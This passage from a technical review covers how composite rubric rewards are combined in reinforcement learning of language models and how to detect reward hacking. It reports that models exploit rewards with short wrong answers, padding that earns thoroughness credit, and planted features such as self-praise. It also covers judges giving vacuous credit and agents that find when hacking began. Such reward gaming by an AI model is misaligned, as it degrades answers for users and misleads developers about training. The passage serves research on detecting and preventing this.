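The larger model solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts (pass@4) when trained with TAG and the brevity bonus, compared with 22.0% with an equal sum and 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. Its answers were 44% shorter with TAG than with correctness-only training.

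The minimum did badly for a different reason from the sum. With the sum, guessing earned more reward than the TAG model's behaviour. When the brevity bonus is used, the minimum rewards only answers that are both correct and short. The larger model trained on the minimum gave such answers 20.5% of the time by guessing, compared with 33.2% for the model trained with TAG, so the TAG model would have earned more reward under the minimum. Training got stuck on guessing because it was the easiest way to start earning reward.

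Gating did not eliminate short, wrong answers. For the smaller model, they made up about 7% of responses after correctness-only training and 39% after training with TAG, even though they receive no reward. The model apparently learned to answer briefly and did so even on problems that it couldn't solve briefly.

### Copies inside a gate

With TAG, r copies of a single auxiliary criterion have the same effect as multiplying its λ by r. Three copies of brevity cut the reward for a correct but long answer from 1/2 to 1/4, while a wrong answer still earns nothing. Extra copies might therefore lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested different λ values on the smaller model, accuracy was 28.2% at λ = 1, 25.6% at λ = 2 and 25.4% at λ = 4, the equivalent of one, two and four copies. Both drops from λ = 1 are only slightly larger than the measurement noise of about two points.

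An extra copy of the anchor instead weakens the incentive to be brief. One copy serves as the gate and the other becomes an auxiliary that every correct answer satisfies, so a correct but long answer earns 2/3 rather than 1/2. The extra copy doesn't reward wrong answers.

Over-counting still skews the balance between auxiliaries. In the running example with correctness as the anchor, a correct response that is thorough but not concise scores 4/5, while one that is concise but not thorough scores 2/5. With a single thoroughness criterion, both score 2/3. A gate protects the anchor from redundant criteria, but the other properties still need block weights.

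### Electing the anchor

Designers often know which criterion should come first. For cases where they don't, Li and colleagues train a separate model on each criterion for 300 steps and choose the criterion that changes the model least. They measure the change by how much more likely the trained model's text is, per token, under the trained model than under the starting model. A shortcut tends to produce text that the starting model would almost never write, so it gives a high figure. The auxiliary criteria changed the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did, and the procedure selected correctness every time.

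Exact copies don't affect this choice, because each criterion has its own run and copies would tie. But a criterion that every response already passes would be chosen automatically, because GRPO would make no updates in its run and the model would not move. The gate would then always be open, making TAG an ordinary sum. The procedure also needs one run per criterion, which is impractical when each prompt has its own list of 30 criteria.

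### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with equally weighted scores for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. They call this *aggregation-induced reward hacking*, because each score is reasonable but their sum leads the policy to produce short, well-formatted, wrong answers.

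Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, increases a criterion's weight if its average score is below that of the others, if its scores vary widely, or if it has stopped improving. The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Accuracy at twice the weight of each other score | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
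| Equal weights with GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

GDPO did much better here than the closely related MO-GRPO did in Li and colleagues' tests, although the trained model still scored below the untrained one. The tasks differ too much to attribute GDPO's better result to its second standardisation. The model here could already solve over half the problems before training and had a budget of 3,000 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues gave a bonus for staying under 200.

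The format and length scores are far apart before training, but after training they are within a point of each other in every row. Yuan and colleagues explain that a response that reaches the token limit often fails both requirements, because it never closes the required tags. Both scores therefore came to depend largely on whether the response finished before the limit, and that one behaviour carried up to two thirds of the total weight.

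Doubling the weight on accuracy gives it half the total and leaves the other half to format and length together, as if they were a single criterion. This recovered 8.4 of the 18.4 points of accuracy lost with equal weights, but training still made the model less accurate. The partial recovery suggests that double counting may have caused some of the loss, though more weight on accuracy might have helped as much even if format and length didn't overlap.

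Adaptive weights fail the copy test, but less badly than fixed ones. Suppose average scores are 0.9 for thoroughness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.6 for concision. If the weights depend only on the signal for low scores, at Yuan and colleagues' default setting, thoroughness gets 8% of the weight when one criterion measures it and 24% when three do. Fixed equal weights would give it 33% and 60%. But if thoroughness had the lowest average score, all three copies would gain weight at once.

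The method helped less when a learned reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. The average score was only about half a point higher than with equal weights for each of the two models tested. The same reward model also produced the final scores, so this test could not show whether the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Training on one group at a time

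*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) sorts all criteria into five groups: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. To avoid adding scores for different properties together, each stage of training uses the weighted average of the scores from one group, and the next stage uses another group.

A group's effective weight is then the time spent training on it. If the three thoroughness criteria all belong to the completeness group, they share one stage, and adding a fourth copy doesn't lengthen it. Copies still count several times within their own group, and a property that appears in two groups is rewarded in two stages. The order also matters, since a later stage can undo what the model learned in an earlier one.

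On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, alternating training beat the usual weighted sum at all four model sizes, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each step took about half as long or less. However, these scores came from Qwen3-32B, the same judge used in training. A more informative test used a 4-billion-parameter judge in training and then scored the results with the 32-billion-parameter judge as well. The smaller judge gave alternating training 0.84 and the weighted sum 0.85, while the larger judge gave them 0.66 and 0.63, so the gap between the judges was smaller for alternating training.

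Lan attributes the gains to higher variance. The combined reward had a variance of 0.10 within a group of responses, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes, and Lan argues that smaller differences give a weaker signal. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a uniform reduction in spread. High variance also doesn't show that a rubric is good. In Lan's formula, averaging reduces variance less when the scores are more correlated, so a rubric made of exact copies of one criterion would lose no variance.

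### Training for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng assume only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy on the starting policy's behaviour. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward that meets this assumption. This discourages the policy from moving into behaviour where the proxy gives little information about the true reward.

The correlation alone does not show which way the weights are wrong. In the earlier calculation, the five-criterion reward had a correlation of 0.87 with what the designer wants, but its correlation with an objective that values thoroughness alone is 0.90. A method that uses only the correlation has to guard against both possibilities, so it provides no basis for moving weight from thoroughness to correctness. It can limit the damage from over-counting, but correcting the weights requires knowing what the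 criteria mean.

### Matching the rule to the task

For most rubrics, a weighted sum with one weight per block is the sensible default. It gives credit for partial progress and lets designers state how much of one property they would trade for another. If the criteria's scores have very different spreads, designers can standardise each block's average before adding.

A gate is better when failing one requirement makes the rest worthless, as a wrong dose does in medical advice. In the running example, a gate on correctness combined with one weight for the thoroughness block gives the thorough, wrong response 0 and the correct, concise one 2/3. The gate needs a dependable check, because a response that wrongly passes receives all its other rewards. Li and colleagues used answer keys and unit tests. A language-model judge that wrongly accepts 10% or 20% of criteria would be a much weaker gate.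 The model also has to pass the gate sometimes. If 5% of its responses are correct, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct response, and the model learns nothing from them.

The minimum suits short lists of essential requirements that the model already meets fairly often. For longer lists, a gate on the one or two essential requirements keeps some of that strictness while rewarding progress on the others. Strict priority makes sense when the designer would refuse any trade between criteria, such as safety and style.

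Dropout may suit long, automatically written rubrics with too many criteria for anyone to check every block. It can run on top of corrected block weights, and a rate between 30% and 50% is a reasonable starting point. Adaptive weights are more suitable for a handful of criteria that apply to every prompt, because their averages can then be compared from one step to the next. These weights need an upper limit, since a criterion that no response can satisfy will always appear to lag and will keep gaining weight.

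## Detecting that a composite reward has been gamed

A rising reward curve looks much the same whether a model is improving or gaming its reward, so developers need other evidence. The checks that take the least work reuse verdicts the training judge has already given. Others need extra judging, and one needs a new training run. It makes sense to run them in that order.

### Counting each block once

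GRPO uses only the total reward, so a training script may discard the individual verdicts. Saving them adds almost no overhead and lets a developer compute a *merged score*, which is the reward with every block counted once, at its intended weight.

Suppose that during training on the running example, the average score on each of the three thoroughness criteria rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while correctness falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and concision from 0.6 to 0.4.

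| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite reward, (3t + c + b)/5 | 0.56 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| Merged score, (t + c + b)/3 | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.03 |

The composite reward goes up while the merged score goes down. Splitting the change in the composite reward by block shows that the whole gain came from thoroughness, which added 0.18, while correctness and concision each subtracted 0.04.

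This check works only if the criteria are grouped into the right blocks. If the designer had not grouped "leaves out nothing the reader would need" with the other two thoroughness criteria, there would be four units instead of three, the merged score would rise from 0.575 to 0.625, and the warning would disappear.

It also requires knowing the intended weights. If the designer wanted thoroughness to count for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the merged score would stay at 0.59, and with any more weight on thoroughness it would rise. Designers should therefore settle the intended weights before they look at the curves. A rubric's existing weights may be a poor guide. Aich and colleagues found that in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the criteria with more weight tended to be those that a panel of simulated experts considered less essential.

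The composite reward may have been gamed even if the merged score rises, because both are computed from the same judge verdicts. If the judge mistakes padding for thoroughness while correctness and concision hold steady, the merged score and the composite reward both go up.

Small changes can also be noise. If the merged scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.3, and two checkpoints each answer 300 prompts once, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.024. A fall of 0.03 is barely distinguishable from chance. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is below 0.01. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint also helps, because otherwise a harder set of prompts can look like a decline.

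### Following overlap through training

Blocks found before training can go out of date, as with the stock paragraph that mentions both side effects and alternatives. A developer can check for this by recomputing each block's variance share and the effective number of criteria from the saved verdicts. In the running example, if the correlation between the three thoroughness criteria rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the effective number of criteria falls from 4.5 to 2.8.

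Variance share is easy to misread late in training because it shrinks as a block's pass rate approaches 100%. In the example above, suppose the thoroughness criteria have pairwise correlations of 0.8 and no other pair of criteria is correlated. The block's share then falls from 81% to 72% as its pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, even though the policy favours thoroughness more than before.

Saturation also hides new blocks, since φ is undefined for criteria that every response passes. Pooling responses from early and late checkpoints can get around this. If two criteria pass independently in 10% of early responses each, and both pass in all late responses, φ is 0.82 in an equal mixture. But φ would be the same if the policy had learned two separate skills, so pooling suggests which criteria to investigate without showing that they belong to the same block.

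Re-estimating the blocks requires more responses per prompt than a training step usually provides, but only for a few prompts. When the blocks change, the developer should also recompute the merged score for old checkpoints, because otherwise a jump in the curve may come from the new blocks instead of the policy.

The policy's *entropy* measures how varied its next-token choices are, and computing it requires no judging. Yang and colleagues averaged it over steps 300 to 600 of their larger science runs, when the gold score was mostly falling. The average was 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with independent dropout and 0.356 with Block Dropout. Low entropy fits their finding that the model trained without dropout had settled on a template. But a model that has learned a sound way to answer may also become less varied, so low entropy is only a reason to read some responses.

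### Scores from outside the reward

A natural next step is to score the policy on held-out criteria, which are one or two new criteria per property that the designer never includes in the reward. If scores on the three original thoroughness criteria rise by 0.3 and the score on a new one barely changes, the policy has probably learned something specific to the originals. The designer should look at each property separately, because the total from a held-out list with several thoroughness criteria would over-count thoroughness again. If the same language model writes both lists, both may omit the same things.

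A gold judge catches wrong verdicts, but by itself it doesn't reveal double counting, because given the same rubric it also scores thoroughness three times. Calculating both the composite and merged totals from its verdicts solves this. The table continues the example, with gold scores that start at 0.56 (composite) and 0.60 (merged), and assumes that the judges agree on correctness and concision.

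| Thoroughness after training, by the gold judge's verdicts | Gold composite | Gold merged score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (the whole gain is real) | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 0.65 (half the gain is real) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 (none of the gain is real) | 0.48 | 0.47 |

In the first row, the training judge is right and the weights are the problem. In the last row, the gold composite itself falls, which suggests a problem with the training judge. In the middle row, the merged score drops by 0.08 but the gold composite barely changes, so a developer who looked only at the gold composite might conclude that training had been harmless.

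Gold judging is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel makes three calls to frontier models for every criterion on every prompt. With about 26 criteria per prompt, checking 300 prompts takes over 23,000 calls per checkpoint.

A trained model may give a bad response that the starting model would also have given. Yao and colleagues therefore look only at prompts on which the trained model earns more reward than the starting model. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the share of the trained model's responses to these prompts that a stronger model labels as reward hacking. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacked, and reward rose on 50 of the prompts, 30 of which have hacked responses. The newly rewarded failure rate is 60%, compared with 40% overall, so reward rose more often on hacked responses than on the others.

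Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings and concluded that training had created new failures. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't strictly prove it, because the starting model's responses to those 30 prompts might also have been hacked. Labelling both sets of responses would show whether the failures were new, but it would double the labelling work.

A judge that never sees the rubric can detect faults in it. The judge's overall preference can't distinguish a missing property from an over-counted one, but separate ratings for each property might. If concision gets worse in the running example, the weights are suspect, because the rubric already includes concision. If safety, which the rubric omits, gets worse, the rubric may need a new criterion. These ratings depend on the judge's instructions and biases, such as favoring long answers.

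Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a check that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's own instructions, sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and measured how probable those responses were with and without the rubric. The gap is

Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

per token. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model comes to write, unprompted, the way it would if it could see the rubric. In each of four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts, and it peaked within 100 steps of that reward. With the weak training judge, it stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end or very nearly so.

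With the stronger training judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, but on medical prompts, judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one. The gap was therefore useful for detecting a lenient judge but not a faulty rubric. It would probably not reveal double counting either, because a policy that learns to favour thoroughness becomes more like one that has been given a rubric full of thoroughness criteria, so the gap would still close.

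### Editing one property at a time

If a developer suspects that one property earns credit several times, the most direct check is to change that property in a response and count how many verdicts change. About 100 responses from the current policy should be enough to start with. For each one, a person or a strong model writes three edited versions:

- one with a real change, such as accurate extra detail on points already covered;
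- one with an imitation of that change, such as new headings and generic sentences that add no information;
- one with a neutral paraphrase.

The training judge then scores all four versions. In the running example, extra detail should satisfy "gives enough detail" without affecting the other two thoroughness criteria. If all three scores change together, detail alone can earn three fifths of the reward. If the imitation also earns credit, the judge is applying the criteria incorrectly.

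The paraphrase shows how much verdicts change by chance. If a judge reverses 5% of its verdicts when it reads a reworded response, an average of 1.5 verdicts on a 30-criterion rubric will change even though the content is the same. The test takes 400 judge calls, as many as GRPO makes for 25 prompts with groups of 16.

A response's score can't rise on criteria it already passes, so late in training it is better to remove a property from a response than to add it. Edits also have side effects. For example, adding detail may make a response fail the concision criterion. When one edit changes the scores on several criteria, the designer still has to decide whether those criteria are redundant or separately valuable.

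Fan and Yoon (2026) ran a similar test in *MetaRubric*, but to find out whether a judge withdraws credit when the required content is removed. They took 1,000 responses judged correct during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each in two ways. One edit deleted everything needed to satisfy a particular criterion and left the generic statements. The control deleted generic statements and left the required content. The table shows how often responses still received credit for the criterion after each edit.

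| Training judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content made only 11 points more difference than deleting filler. Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*. In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether that varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask for the patient's location. The response says only that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

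The percentages depend on the edits being complete, since a judge could reasonably credit any trace of the content that GPT-5.5 failed to remove. But it is hard to attribute a figure of 82% to incomplete edits.

The test detects faulty judging but not double counting, because Fan and Yoon measured only the criterion that each edit targeted. Recording the verdicts on the other criteria too would show how many criteria depend on the same content. If the judge returns all its verdicts in one call, this would require no extra calls.

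A lenient judge would still hide much of the overlap. If each of three redundant criteria keeps its credit 82% of the time after the content is removed, only 0.54 of them lose it on average. The count is low because the judge's verdicts hardly depend on the content, but a developer might conclude that the three criteria barely overlap. Counts from an edit test are therefore more reliable when a gold judge gives the verdicts.

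As a remedy, Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. Removing these evidence checks, along with a cap on unsupported claims across the whole response, lowered the trained model's score by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 2.59 on a dental X-ray benchmark. Each configuration was trained once. Taking the lowest score makes verdicts stricter, but a criterion that appears three times would still count three times.

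### Retraining with more or fewer copies

The checks so far examine responses or their scores. They can show that a reward over-counts thoroughness and that correctness fell during training, but not that the over-counting caused the fall. Of the checks described here, only retraining with copies of a criterion added or removed tests whether redundancy caused the trained behaviour.

As in the experiment proposed earlier, the runs should differ only in the copies or their weights. For exact copies, the simplest method is to keep every criterion on the list and change the weights, so that the judge reads the same text in every run. In the running example, thoroughness could have a total weight of 1, 3 or 5, with correctness and concision at 1 each. If over-counting caused the loss of correctness, the loss should be smaller at a weight of 1 than at 3, and larger at 5.

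If correctness declines equally in all three runs, the cause is something other than over-counting. A partial recovery at the lowest weight suggests that over-counting was one of several causes. Deleting criteria is a separate experiment, because it also shortens the list that the judge reads and may remove a requirement that the others don't cover.

The main obstacle is compute, since one run per condition is rarely enough to separate an effect from ordinary variation between runs. A version that needs less compute starts from a checkpoint saved just before correctness began to fall, and continues once with the old reward weights and once with the corrected ones. Restarting need not disturb a run much. When Yang and colleagues resumed their runs to extend them to two epochs, the gold scores from the original and resumed runs agreed to within 0.7 points where the two met.

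Branching tests only whether new weights stop the decline from that point on. A full rerun may give a different result, because a reward can have different effects at different stages of training. Fan and Yoon's method, which revises the rubric as the policy learns, reached 13.0% on HealthBench-Hard with a 4-billion-parameter model. When they retrained the model using the final rubric from the start, it reached only 9.0%, below the 10.6% from ordinary GRPO.

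None of the studies discussed here includes such a test. The comparison of Block Dropout with independent dropout comes closest, but neither method corrects implied weights.

### Planted faults with a known starting point

Testing a detector requires runs in which someone already knows what went wrong and when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed for this purpose called CHERRL. One judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second looks for a planted feature. The reward is

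R = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main runs.

Wang and colleagues planted four features: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one feature at a time, once on an instruction-following dataset and once on HealthBench. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases on the instruction-following dataset and the fixed format on HealthBench.

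They date the start of hacking with two measurements. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the reward and the clean score. It equals α times the share of responses that earn the bonus, so with α = 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earned it. *Shortcut prevalence* is the share of top-scoring responses in which a pattern-matching program finds the feature. Both are averages over five neighbouring steps. The onset is the first step at which both measurements reach their thresholds. Three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) form 12 combinations, each of which is used to date the onset. The most common date is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

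Neither condition requires the clean score to fall, so this onset marks when the policy adopts the shortcut rather than when quality starts to decline. In the hacked runs, the clean score leveled off or declined afterwards.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset from ordinary training logs. The agent sees the step number, prompt, response, total reward and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus. It can read samples, calculate statistics and write its own analysis programs. It typically compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, and narrows down when it became common. The table compares the better version of this agent with a general coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus, and with a fixed monitor that reads three responses at each of 16 steps.

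| Planted feature | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions: fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| HealthBench: blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | No alert |
| HealthBench: particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | No alert |
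| HealthBench: self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | No alert |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the shortcut spread slowly and the agent's answer was still within the range. The agent cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

All six runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent was also better at identifying when hacking began than what caused it. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the agent's second version came within one step of the reference onset but described the shortcut as a format template. A developer can use its alert to decide where to start reading, but would still need to diagnose the cause.

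An early version of the agent also compared only the first and last checkpoints of one run and dated the onset to step 631, when the reference was step 116. A person could easily make the same mistake. Telling when a shortcut appeared requires responses from the middle of training.

Across the six onsets, shortcuts that tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 training steps generally took hold sooner. Blessing phrases on HealthBench were about as common in successful answers as in others, and hacking began at step 68. Self-praise was associated with failure on both datasets, and hacking began after step 450. Extra detail often accompanies good answers, so a shortcut based on it might appear early, and monitoring should start with the first steps of training.

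Wang and colleagues planted one bias per run and left combinations for future work, so they did not test planted redundancy. However, in two settings they doubled α from 0.5 to 1, which produces the same reward as adding an exact copy of the bonus. With the doubled weight, the planted words reached 20% prevalence on HealthBench at step 80 instead of step 93. In the instruction-following run, the fixed format reached it at step 169 instead of 171. They attribute the format's slow spread to its difficulty, since the untrained model could produce it in only 66% of attempts when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Extra weight may therefore do little to speed up the spread of a behaviour that is hard for the model to produce.

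The same design could be adapted to redundancy, with the merged score as the clean score and the copies in place of the bonus. In the running example, the gap between the composite reward and the merged score rises from −0.04 to +0.09. Because the designer wants thoroughness, the definition of onset would also need to require that the merged score be falling.

### Telling the causes apart

The table shows what to expect when the composite reward has risen but responses have worsened. Each entry compares the trained model with an earlier checkpoint, except in the columns for edits and retraining. The last row shows which checks researchers have tried in published training runs.

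| Fault | Merged score from the training judge | Gold judge with the same rubric | Judge without the rubric | Edits to responses | Retraining with the block counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Falls | Composite rises, merged score falls | Lower ratings for a property on the list | Real change moves several criteria, imitation moves none | Lost properties recover |
| Missing criterion | Rises | Both rise | Lower ratings for a property not on the list | Changing the missing property moves nothing | Little change |
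| Faulty judge | Usually rises | Both stall or fall | Lower ratings for accuracy or substance | Imitation earns credit | Little change |
| Double counting and faulty judge | Rises or falls | Composite rises less or falls, merged score falls | Lower ratings for listed properties and substance | Imitation moves several criteria | Partial recovery |
| Double counting and missing criterion | Falls | Composite rises, merged score falls | Lower ratings for properties on and off the list | Real change moves several criteria, missing property moves none | Partial recovery |
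| Missing criterion and faulty judge | Usually rises | Both stall or fall | Lower ratings for unlisted properties and substance | Imitation earns credit, missing property moves nothing | Little change |
| **Tested in published runs?** | No, inferred | Composite yes, merged score inferred | Yes, but using it to separate these faults is inferred | Deleting content yes, counting criteria inferred | No, inferred |

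The table omits variance share and the effective number of criteria because rising overlap could mean either double counting or a judge that has stopped distinguishing between criteria. Yang and colleagues measured overlap on saved responses from late in training, so its use as a warning during training is also an inference. Researchers have used held-out criteria in published runs, but not to tell these faults apart.

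Aich and colleagues used a classifier to identify planted rubric faults by their pattern of results. Most of its errors came from confusing faults within two similar pairs, and treating each pair as one fault raised its accuracy from 75% to 89.4%. They did not train any models on the damaged rubrics, so this result supports the general approach but not the particular entries above.

A criterion that is much easier to satisfy than the others produces a different pattern. Li and colleagues' arithmetic task, in which a bonus for short answers ruined correctness, had no blocks to merge, so the merged score would have been identical to the composite reward and risen with it. A gold judge would have given the same verdicts. A judge without the rubric would still have detected a decline in correctness, which was on the list of criteria. When these results occur together, the rule for combining scores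 is worth checking before the list of criteria.

If the evidence points to both double counting and a faulty judge, the developer should replace the judge first. The merged score and the edit test both depend on the judge's verdicts, and the overlap between two criteria may shrink once a better judge can tell them apart.
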